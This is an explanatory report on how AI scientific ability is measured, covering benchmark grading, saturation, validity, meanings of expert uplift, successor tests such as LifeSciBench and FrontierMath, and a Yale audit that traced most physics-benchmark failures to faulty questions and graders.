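# Judging AI's Scientific Ability by Its Usefulness to Experts, and How Benchmarks Change Once AI Passes Them

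## What benchmarks measure and what usefulness to experts means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A scientific benchmark might ask for the energy of a quantum system or the product of a chemical reaction. Most systems tested today are large language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, formulas or computer code. AI systems have now passed many of these tests, and some researchers, companies and public bodies ask instead whether an AI system helps experts do research. A test score does not answer that question, and "useful to experts" can mean at least four different things.

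### From a question to a score

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows one question from PHYBench, a set of physics problems, from its statement to its score. In the problem, three identical balls touch one another on a smooth surface, tied together by a rope at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball sits on top, and each ball weighs P. The task is to find the tension T in the rope.

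The top ball, of weight P, pushes the lower three apart. It presses on each with a force of P/√6 along the line between their centres, and the horizontal part of that force is P/(3√2). The two stretches of rope at each lower ball, with tension T, pull it inward with a combined force of √3 × T. Setting this equal to the horizontal push gives T = P/(3√6), or about 0.136 P.

GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, responded with exactly that expression. The benchmark's reference answer, meaning the answer it counts as correct, is √6P/18. The two are equal, because multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 gives the reference answer. A grader, which can be a program, an AI model or a person, decides whether a response matches the reference answer. PHYBench's grader is a program that compares the form of two expressions, and it gave the model's correct answer a score of zero.

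*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is cheap and consistent, but it tends to reject valid answers in a form its programmer did not expect. A large language model that scores other models' outputs, known as an LLM judge, handles free-form answers better, but its verdicts can vary from run to run and have to be checked against those of human experts. Experts are slow and expensive. The guide also sets a standard for questions, which is that two specialists working separately should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on a response. The rope problem easily meets this standard, but specialists often disagree about whether a research plan is promising.

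Models can also give different answers to the same question, so evaluators usually ask it several times. They report mean@k, the average accuracy over k attempts, or pass@k, the share of questions that the model solved in at least one of k attempts. For example, if a model attempts two questions four times each, and solves one all four times and the other once, five of its eight attempts are correct, so mean@4 is 62.5%. It solved both questions at least once, so pass@4 is 100%.

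Whether pass@4 or mean@4 is the more relevant number depends on how hard it is to check an answer. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can run the model four times and keep any proof that passes, so pass@4 describes her situation well. A chemist who needs a month in the laboratory to test each answer should look at mean@4. Pass@k also rises with k even when the model stays the same. A model that solves a given question a quarter of the time has a 68% chance of at least one success in four attempts, and a 94% chance in ten.

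### Saturation and validity

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close together near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure this with a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The standard error is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and close to 0 when the leader is clearly ahead.

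Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 88%. The formula deliberately treats the test as if it had only 20 questions, the square root of 400, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. That gives a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, an R of 0.42 and an index of 0.84, which counts as high saturation. If all 400 questions are counted, the index drops to 0.03. Akhtar and colleagues report that the ranking of benchmarks stays much the same when they vary this setting, but the index values change. The index is therefore a better guide to which of two benchmarks is more saturated than to whether either one is saturated.

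When five models all score 30% on a test and nobody can tell them apart, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation, and a new kind of model may end it. Models that all beat the human average have not necessarily saturated a test either, since they can still differ from one another. A test's ceiling can also be below 100%. If a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, a flawless physicist would score about 90%.

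Akhtar and colleagues add in a footnote that when a *valid* benchmark saturates, people can consider its task solved. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Validity is hard to establish because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, nobody can measure a capability directly, as one can measure a person's height. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer.

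A benchmark can lack several kinds of validity. Content validity means that its questions cover all the important parts of the phenomenon being measured. Ecological validity means that they resemble real settings, and predictive validity means that the score forecasts later performance. Bean and colleagues illustrate a gap in content with an exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on it would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

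Now apply this to the rope problem. A high score on many such problems, fairly graded, is good evidence that a model can solve well-posed mechanics questions. It is much weaker evidence that the model would help a physicist, because somebody else had already chosen the question, fixed the assumptions and made sure that an answer existed. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, a method for evaluating AI research assistants from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, list seven tasks in a scientist's work:

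- posing the question
- running preliminary experiments or simulations where the question needs them
- searching the literature
- generating hypotheses
- designing the tests
- analysing the data
- writing up the findings

The rope problem tests only a small part of the analysis. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink similarly note in *Long-Form Tasks*, written for the British government's AI Security Institute, that short questions test what a model knows, while guiding someone through a complex experiment also takes planning. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the more general point that even when a claim about a capability is well supported, it takes separate evidence to show that a benchmark result will hold in practice.

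### Four meanings of "useful to experts"

Suppose a chemist with an AI assistant wants to replace palladium, an expensive metal, in the catalyst for a drug-making reaction. Someone could call the assistant useful in four quite different scenarios.

Suppose an AI assistant proposes a nickel catalyst to a chemist, and three specialists give the proposal nine out of ten for novelty and feasibility. These scores are expert ratings, meaning specialists' judgments of an AI output. The chemist then spends two months on the proposal, and the compound falls apart in the flask every time. Despite the high ratings, she has achieved less than she would have alone, chemistry has gained nothing, and the assistant has not done anyone's job.

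An AI assistant may have ideas that no specialist finds interesting, but still help a chemist by reading spectra quickly and fixing her analysis scripts. With its help, she might test twelve catalysts in a season instead of eight. Uplift is how much more or better work experts do with an AI system than without it, and here it is 50% more catalysts tested. This counts as uplift even if all twelve catalysts fail and she publishes nothing.

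Uplift is hard to measure because a chemist who works with an AI system for a season never sees what she would have achieved without it. Researchers get around this with a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people at random to work with or without the AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that such a trial measures a change in what people do, whereas a benchmark checks a model's outputs against a fixed test set. Pencharz and colleagues call this kind of trial a human uplift study and regard it as the gold standard for measuring helpfulness. Their control group has the internet but no language model.

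According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, organisations use the word "uplift" in different senses. The AI Security Institute uses it for help that AI might give to people who intend harm. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means improvement from one model version to the next. The research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, which is the only one of the three senses that fits the chemist.

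Substitution, by contrast, means that an AI system does a researcher's job in place of that researcher. Suppose a colleague of the chemist used to plan and analyse the laboratory's routine screening runs, and the laboratory now leaves that whole job to an AI system. The laboratory completes as many runs as before, at the same middling quality. The system has replaced a researcher even though no remaining chemist gets more done, a specialist would call the reports ordinary, and they contain nothing new to the field.

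An AI system can work alone for long stretches without replacing anyone, so autonomy is different from substitution. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades scientific autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 0 AI is an ordinary computational tool, at level 3 it selects and runs experiments within a question that people have set, and at level 4 it pursues a research programme within a broad domain that people have defined. The levels describe how much people intervene, not merit, and the paper asks for capability, reliability and scientific significance to be reported separately. At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, the AI runs experiments for hours or days, but the researcher still sets the direction, verifies the results and decides which of them merit publication. That arrangement could bring a great deal of uplift without yet amounting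 to substitution.

In the last story, the assistant suggests that the reaction passes through a compound that the textbooks rule out. Specialists give the idea two out of ten. The chemist ignores it and posts the transcript online with her other records. A year later, researchers at another laboratory read the transcript, look for the compound and find it. Other groups repeat the experiment, and eventually the textbooks change. This is an accepted contribution, meaning an AI-produced result that the field checks and adopts as new knowledge. Yet the specialists rated the idea poorly, it did not help the chemist's own work, and the system replaced nobody, since people did all the experiments.

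In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) divides problem solving in his field into five stages: producing a proof, verifying it, communicating it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and working it into the definitive theory of the subject. An AI system can speed up the early stages a good deal, but acceptance, in Tao's words, "cannot be optimized purely by the authors and their tools". Chemistry has its own checks, such as repetition in other laboratories, but there too the field decides whether to accept a result.

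### Who counts as an expert

All four meanings depend on what "expert" means. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about that work competently with the people who do it. Contributory expertise is the safer requirement for judging research, but it leaves open how close the judge's own work must be to the research being judged. An article in Physics World argues that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had learned to talk like a specialist, because experience with mathematics, instruments and data carries over. Collins and Evans call this transferable competence "referred expertise".

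A general chemist is an expert on catalysts, but a nickel specialist's expertise may be closer to the topic. *When Cognitive Proximity Leads to Higher Evaluation Decision Quality*, a paper on public research funding, rates this closeness by whether a topic lies outside an evaluator's field, at its boundary or inside it.

An evaluator's position on that scale can change the verdict. The merits of a proposal are often plain to any trained reader, but its faults tend to lie in details of feasibility that only a close specialist knows. A general chemist may admire the nickel catalyst as a clever way to save money, while the specialist knows that such compounds decompose in air. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, suggest this as the likely reason scientists give lower marks to proposals near their own expertise than to distant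 ones. A lower mark is not necessarily more accurate, though. Boudreau and colleagues also suspect that evaluators misread ideas from outside the established way of thinking, which could explain why the compound that the textbooks ruled out received two out of ten. A reader can therefore learn little from an expert rating without knowing who gave it and how close that person's work is to the topic.

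### Two questions that follow

Once AI systems have passed a test, researchers can correct it, replace it with a harder one, accept that the systems have the ability it was meant to measure, or decide that it never measured what mattered. If they choose the last, others may suspect that they changed the standard because a machine had met it.

The other question is whether anyone can measure usefulness to experts as firmly as a test score. Outsiders could show that the rope problem's grader was wrong and correct the score because the problem had a reference answer, which the chemist's season lacks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift poorly defined and therefore hard to measure, and recommends that uplift studies describe how AI changes people's work instead of testing for a single yes or no. That may be sensible advice for understanding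 how people use AI, but such a study doesn't, on its own, set a definite standard for an AI system to pass or fail.

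## How benchmarks saturate and are replaced

Benchmarks usually start out hard because their makers design them that way. In *LabBench*, a test of laboratory decisions, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) describe reworking any task that a solver passes trivially. A low first score therefore partly reflects how the makers chose the questions.

Scores then rise, sometimes very fast, as developers release new models. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 ten times on each of eight biology tests. The top score on the text-only part of one, the Virology Capabilities Test, rose more than fourfold over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

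Once the leading models have similar scores near the top of a benchmark, people can write harder questions in the same format, correct faulty questions and reference answers, or switch to a different kind of task. In June 2026, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) introduced harder questions in the format of GeneBench, a test of genetic data analysis that was less than six months old. Sometimes developers stop reporting results on a test. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that makers decide at the outset what would make them revise, expand or retire a benchmark.

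### What goes along with saturation

Akhtar and colleagues also tried to find out which benchmarks saturate and why. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 model cards and technical reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. From these they kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had a clear scoring procedure and an up-to-date leaderboard. They added widely cited tests and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers annotated the benchmarks, and the analysis covers 14 properties that might affect saturation, including age, size, answer format and who wrote the questions.

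The study's saturation index measures only how close the top scores are to each other, not how close they are to the actual ceiling, because it uses the highest score so far as its estimate of the ceiling. If the five best models on a 400-question test all score between 27% and 30%, the index is 0.96, which counts as very high saturation, even though every model gets most of the questions wrong.

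By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. Some of these may be stagnant rather than saturated, but a large share of well-known tests no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

The study's findings about what causes saturation are much less certain. For example, 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Akhtar and colleagues present this as a rise with age, but the trend is not statistically significant. The study may also understate a real effect of age, because it included only benchmarks with a current leaderboard. Developers tend to drop a test once every model passes it, so this requirement would exclude many old saturated tests.

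Private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, are another example. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private. About two of those four should be saturated if secrecy made no difference, and about one if it halved the risk, which is too small a gap to detect with four benchmarks.

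Benchmarks with questions that specialists chose or wrote were less saturated than others of a similar age, so expert curation did seem to protect them. But crowdsourced tests were older on average, and experts may write harder questions, in which case a crowdsourced test of equal difficulty would last as long. The protection may also be temporary. The study cites ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, as an expert-curated benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series.

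Along with the effect of age, the study's most consistent finding is that larger tests saturate less. This is partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions. In the earlier example, with scores of 92% and 88%, the index would fall from 0.84 to 0.41 if the test had 10,000 questions instead of 400. A larger test measures the gap between scores more precisely, which is a good reason to write more questions, but models would not necessarily take longer to master it.

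An experiment could settle whether keeping questions secret slows saturation. The makers of a new benchmark could write 1,000 questions, publish a random half, keep the rest secret and track models' scores on both halves for several years. Because the split would be random, a widening gap between the scores would have to come from publication. The study by Akhtar and colleagues is good evidence that saturation is common, but only weak evidence about how to prevent it. They call for causal studies that compare different patterns of exposure.

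### From MMLU to unsolved problems

MMLU, a test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% on it, compared with 25% for guessing, and by March 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86%. MMLU-Pro followed in June 2024, with harder questions and up to ten options each, so guessing would score only about 10%. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 89% on MMLU but only 73% on MMLU-Pro. By the end of 2025, the best models were scoring close to 90% on MMLU-Pro as well.

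GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from November 2023, lasted longer than most benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 39% on it, while specialists in the relevant fields scored 65%. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says GPQA had "remarkable staying power" but is now "clearly saturated".

GPQA has had more than one kind of successor. *BABE* (2026), a paper on a newer biology test, describes SuperGPQA as a scaled-up version of GPQA. Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, departed further from GPQA by adding short-answer questions, images and humanities topics. The best models initially scored below 10%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% without tools in November 2025, though some of the exam's reference answers are wrong.

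In mathematics, Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. Its problems are original and difficult, and a program can check the answers. At first, models solved fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the second version of Tier 4.

Epoch AI had meanwhile started FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. It can't saturate the way GPQA did, because nobody knows the answers in advance. A single percentage score would mean little, though, because one problem might be far deeper than the next. Epoch AI expects each problem to serve as a case study.

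Its essay presents this as part of a more general approach. Classic reasoning tests use only text, are easy to grade, take an expert at most several hours and contain tasks that human experts can do. The essay suggests designing tests that lack at least one of these features. For example, Epoch AI's staff laid out the labelled parts of an IKEA kit and asked models when the instructions first used each part. Top models scored around 40%, although people seem to be able to do the task in well under half an hour.

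Longer tasks are another option, though they can saturate too. On GraphWalks, which requires a model to track a lot of data at once, Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%. For work that is hard to grade, the essay recommends using people who already judge such work. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones.

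### Tests that copy working science

Biologists and AI companies have changed their tests in much the same way. The newer ones use messy files, require decisions and give partial credit. LifeSciBench, which OpenAI released in June 2026, is one of the largest.

*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists, each with a PhD and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The team first asked practising scientists what they do most often, and sorted the replies into seven kinds of work, such as analysing data, designing experiments and judging whether a laboratory finding matters for patients. About half of the tasks come with files such as gel images, spreadsheets or gene sequences. The model gives one response and cannot ask for clarification, but it can search the internet.

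One task supplies gene-activity data from a slice of a cervical tumour. The model must sort the spots on the slice into four clusters, identify the main cell type in each and recommend one or two targeted therapies. An automated grader checks the response against a rubric, which lists criteria and the points each is worth. The model gets 10 points for finding that two of the clusters are tumour, 10 for finding that none consists of immune cells, and 6 for suggesting a particular drug while stating that it is not yet standard treatment for this cancer. It passes if it earns at least 70% of the available points.

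Adding up points in this way can let a response pass without its most important part. The printed version of this rubric has 76 points, 22 of them for recommending suitable targets and drugs. A response that recommended no therapy but got everything else right would earn 54 points, or 71%, and pass, even though a doctor who asked this question would mainly want the recommendation. The full rubric has further criteria about the tumour's antigens, the molecules these drugs target, and a response that also met those would pass by a wider margin.

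GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, did best of the five models tested, passing 36.1% of the tasks with an average score of 57.6%. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6%, GPT-5.4 20.7% and xAI's Grok 4.3 13.0%. Every model failed every attempt at 171 of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues' index for these pass rates is about 0.01, so the test separated the models well in June 2026.

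GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or web links. It passed only 14.8% of tasks that required an exact numerical answer. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) suggests that stricter grading explains some of this, since a small mistake in calculation or formatting can make an otherwise good response fail. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time.

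A separate group of 453 experts reviewed the tasks, and 98.3% agreed that they were realistic. This is evidence of ecological validity, but nobody tested whether scientists who use a high-scoring model get more done. Liu and colleagues make the same point and suggest comparing scores with studies of working laboratories. They also disclose that OpenAI developed both the test and some of the systems it evaluates, including the highest-scoring one.

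BioBasicsBench, from November 2026, covers more routine work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing tests rely on charts and images that researchers picked for scientific papers, whereas everyday lab work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. According to the Chinese news article *AI科学家的最后一关* (DeepTech, 2026), OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo drew 100 tasks from real experiments. The tasks require a model to interpret gels, plates of colonies, microscope images and instrument readings, to spot errors, and to decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

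GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points on average, up from 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task it correctly distinguished two band patterns on a gel but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. The same model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so success at advanced mathematics doesn't guarantee that a model can read a plate accurately.

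Interpreting a result is also easier than producing one. DeepTech describes another test, AI Scientists' Last Exam, which connected seven models to automated laboratories. The models proposed recipes, such as one for a liquid of a given colour. Machines mixed them and measured the results, which the models used to choose the next recipe. The test included 4,079 real experiments. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on this kind of task in a simulation and 16.46 with real equipment. With eight ingredients, none of 54 real runs met the strict target.

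The organisers also made the liquid-handling equipment drift without telling the models. In 12 of the 20 affected runs, the model got back to its target. Claude, one of the models, retested an old recipe, found a different result and concluded that the system had changed. But it kept using measurements from before the change alongside new ones, and recovered only in the last round. A simulation whose behaviour stayed constant would not have revealed this mistake.

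Each of the 20 tasks in Reilly and colleagues' LabBench gives a model the records that a real laboratory had at some point and asks for the next step. The grading criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so a model could lose points for proposing an equally good experiment that nobody there tried. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), an independent run of a test on scientific images, has models attempt every task three times. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, got only two more tasks right on all three attempts than GPT-6 Astra did.

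| Test | Tasks | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench, June 2026 | 750 | Tasks with at least 70% of the points | 36.1% |
| LabBench, September 2026 | 20 | Criteria met, averaged over tasks | 40.8% |
| VIALS-AA, November 2026 | 161 | Tasks answered correctly all three times | 64% |
| BioBasicsBench, November 2026 | 100 | Share of available points | 66.7% |

The scores in this table cannot show which of the four tests is hardest, because they measure different things and the testers did not run the same models on every test. The best LifeSciBench score, for example, is based on passes and would be 57.6% if it were based on average points.

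### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Replacing benchmarks makes it hard to track progress over time. If an old model was tested only on MMLU and a new one only on FrontierMath, their scores cannot be compared directly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) compare such models using a method similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI uses the same method for the Epoch Capabilities Index, its running measure of how capable models are.

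The method gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

One can read the score as the chance that the model gets a randomly chosen question right. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α measures how sharply scores rise with ability, and it is gentler when the questions vary more in difficulty.

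In Ho and colleagues' estimates GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.97 and GPT-5 2.65. Now imagine an old test with a difficulty of 1.5 and a new one with a difficulty of 2.5, both with a slope of 4. The formula predicts these scores:

| Model | Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 60% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.97 | 87% | 11% |
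| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 65% |

Suppose GPT-4 took only the old test, GPT-5 took only the new one, and Claude took both. Claude scored 87% on the old test, which puts it 0.47 units above that test's difficulty, and 11% on the new test, which puts it 0.53 units below that test's difficulty. The new test is therefore 1.00 units harder. GPT-4's score of 60% puts it 0.10 units above the difficulty of the old test, and GPT-5's score of 65% puts it 0.15 units above the difficulty of the new one. GPT-5 is therefore 1.05 units ahead of GPT-4 (1.00 + 0.15 − 0.10), although they never took the same test.

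This example takes the slopes as known. Ho and colleagues estimated the slopes, abilities and difficulties together, from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences matter in the formula, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. They found that the best models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year. The ability estimates also agree well with separate measurements of how long a task a model can complete, in human working time.

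The estimates become imprecise when a model gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong. If GPT-5 had scored 98% on the old test instead of 99%, its estimated ability would fall by 0.18 units, or nearly four months of progress at that rate. On the new test, scoring one percentage point lower would reduce it by only 0.01 units, or about a week. Once the best models have passed most of the tests, their estimated abilities depend on the few that are still hard, and a lucky run on one of those can change the estimate a lot.

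The difficulty of a very hard test is uncertain too. If the only model to take it scores 1%, the formula rates the test about half a year of progress harder than if the model had scored 3%. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well. FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the hardest tests in their data in December 2025, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of its second version. An overestimate of the test's difficulty could explain this, but so could unusually fast progress.

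The formula also assumes that a good enough model can score 100%, which isn't true if some reference answers are wrong. If a tenth of the answers on the old test were wrong, the formula would place even a flawless model only 0.55 units above the test's difficulty.

Even with plenty of accurate, hard tests, a single score doesn't show what each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The choice of tests therefore affects the ranking. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and draws on tests of coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Laboratory work is not one of these categories, so a model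 could get much better at reading gels without its index changing.

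## What experts found when they re-graded science benchmarks

In 2026, physicists who used AI in their work thought better of it than you would expect from its scores on physics benchmarks. In Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in high-energy theory and finishing a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. The model was so sloppy that he needed his own expertise to check its work. Yet the newer GPT-5.6-Sol scored only 32.3% on CritPt, a set of research-style physics problems, and 47.3% on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam.

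In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team, tried to explain the mismatch. Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed six physics benchmarks, each checking only text-only questions in their own subfield that had a definite final answer. The team attributed most of the mismatch to the benchmarks themselves.

### Sorting the failures

The reviewers gave each failure one of three labels. "Model error" means the question and reference answer are sound but the model's answer is wrong. "Grader error" means the model's answer is right but the grader marked it wrong. "Benchmark error" means the question or its reference answer is faulty, for instance because the question leaves out an assumption the answer depends on.

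The rope problem is a grader error, because PHYBench's program rejected a correct formula. Reviewers found 40 grader errors among the 56 PHYBench questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. PRISM-Physics, which also grades with a program that follows fixed rules, rejected a set of answers about a diver slowing down in water, although the reviewer noted that "The two responses are identical."

The reference answer to one HLE-Physics question is wrong. In the question, an observer sees four stars with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle, and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j.

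The angles change with the observer's motion, but in relativity the ratio of (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) to (1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) is the same for every observer. For the first observer all the angles are equal, so the ratio is 1. The answer for the second observer is therefore (1 − cos θ₁₂)/(1 − cos θ₂₃) = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, which is what GPT-5.6-Sol answered. The reference answer, −√2, cannot be right because 1 − cos θ is never negative.

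Other questions have more than one right answer because they leave out information. One CritPt challenge asks for the lowest energy, to three decimal places, of the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which quantum spins sit on a hexagonal lattice. It sets the strength of the coupling between spins to 1 but does not give the energy formula, which some physicists write with Pauli matrices σ and others with spin operators S = σ/2. Each term multiplies two neighbouring spins, so the energy is four times smaller with spin operators. Two physicists could therefore both solve the problem correctly and get different answers. The reviewer's only change was to add the formula, written with Pauli matrices.

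Reviewers repaired faulty questions where they could in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, a set of questions on the theory of solids and liquids. They removed faulty questions from the other four benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues then ran the models again on the remaining questions.

| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions kept | GPT-5.6-Sol, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
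| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 116 of 202 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 87 of 100 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 74 of 100 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 82 of 100 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 49 of 50 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 54 of 70 | 32.3% → 87.5% |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 | | |

The scores are mean@4, except the first CritPt score, which is a mean@5 from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Of the 308 errors, 63% were benchmark errors, 31% were grader errors and 6% were model errors.

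The total combines two kinds of count. On CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the reviewers checked every question they took on, so GPT-5.6-Sol may have passed some of the 51 they found faulty. On the other four benchmarks, they checked only the 250 questions that the model had failed. The causes of failure are therefore clearer for those 250, of which 143 were benchmark errors, 95 were grader errors and 12 were model errors.

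Even so, the 12 model errors do not mean that GPT-5.6-Sol rarely makes mistakes, because on HLE-Physics and PHYBench it had up to five attempts at each question, and a single success kept the question out of the audit. The reviewers recorded only 8 model errors on HLE-Physics, but when the model took the 116 remaining questions again, it got 19 of them wrong in at least three of four attempts. In one, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In another, it applied a rule about the centre of mass to the places where fragments of a projectile landed, although the fragments could land at different times.

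### How far to trust the corrected scores

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because the corrections removed 86 of the 202 questions. The scores are equivalent to about 95 correct answers out of 202 before the corrections and about 91 out of 116 after.

Removing the questions was right if they were all faulty, but reviewers looked for faults only in questions that the model had failed. Any mistaken verdict of "benchmark error" therefore raised the model's score. Faulty questions that the model had passed, perhaps by guessing what the writer had in mind, stayed in the test.

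The reviewers on these four benchmarks saw not only the question and reference answer but also the model's response and a preliminary review by an AI system, either of which could have swayed them. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 questions, and they chose different labels for 56. Most of these disagreements were about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader, which doesn't affect the model's record. In 22 cases one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not, and a third reviewer decided. If all 22 had gone against the model, it would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 cases, or 14%. Disagreement between reviewers therefore doesn't threaten the main finding, but these figures wouldn't reveal a bias the reviewers shared, such as deference to a fluent AI answer.

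CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence, because Ansari and colleagues used the same grader before and after the repairs and kept 49 of the 50 questions. The score rose from the equivalent of about 30 correct answers to about 43. The team asked reviewers to sketch their own approach to each problem before reading the reference solution. However, the repairs may have made some questions easier. One question asks which of four statements about a quantum magnet are true. One of the statements, that the magnet has a symmetry-breaking transition, holds only when a magnetic field, g, is zero. The repaired version adds "at g = 0", so a solver no longer has to notice the condition.

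CritPt has the largest gap between its leaderboard results and the reviewers' findings. Its official reference answers are secret, so one specialist solved each challenge independently before comparing the model's responses with that solution, which helped guard against being influenced by the model's answer. But the specialists could use AI tools, and a specialist who relied on one may have made the same mistake as the model being tested. The team covered only 56 of the 70 challenges because it lacked people with the right expertise. They repaired 19 and dropped two.

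Before any repairs, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 challenges. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set, about twice the 32.3% that Artificial Analysis reported. Neither the repairs nor the choice of challenges can explain a gap of that size. Ansari and colleagues think most of it comes from differences in evaluation, and point to the grader errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics.

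One such difference is that GPT-5.6-Sol could use tools in the Yale runs, whereas Artificial Analysis runs the original CritPt problems without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Tools may have helped GPT-5.6-Sol, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved in the Yale runs without them, from 17.7% on the full set to 54.6% on the 54 repaired challenges. Even if it had failed all 16 others, it would have scored 42% on the full 70, more than double its original score. The remaining possible causes are the official grader and the secret reference answers, which outsiders cannot inspect.

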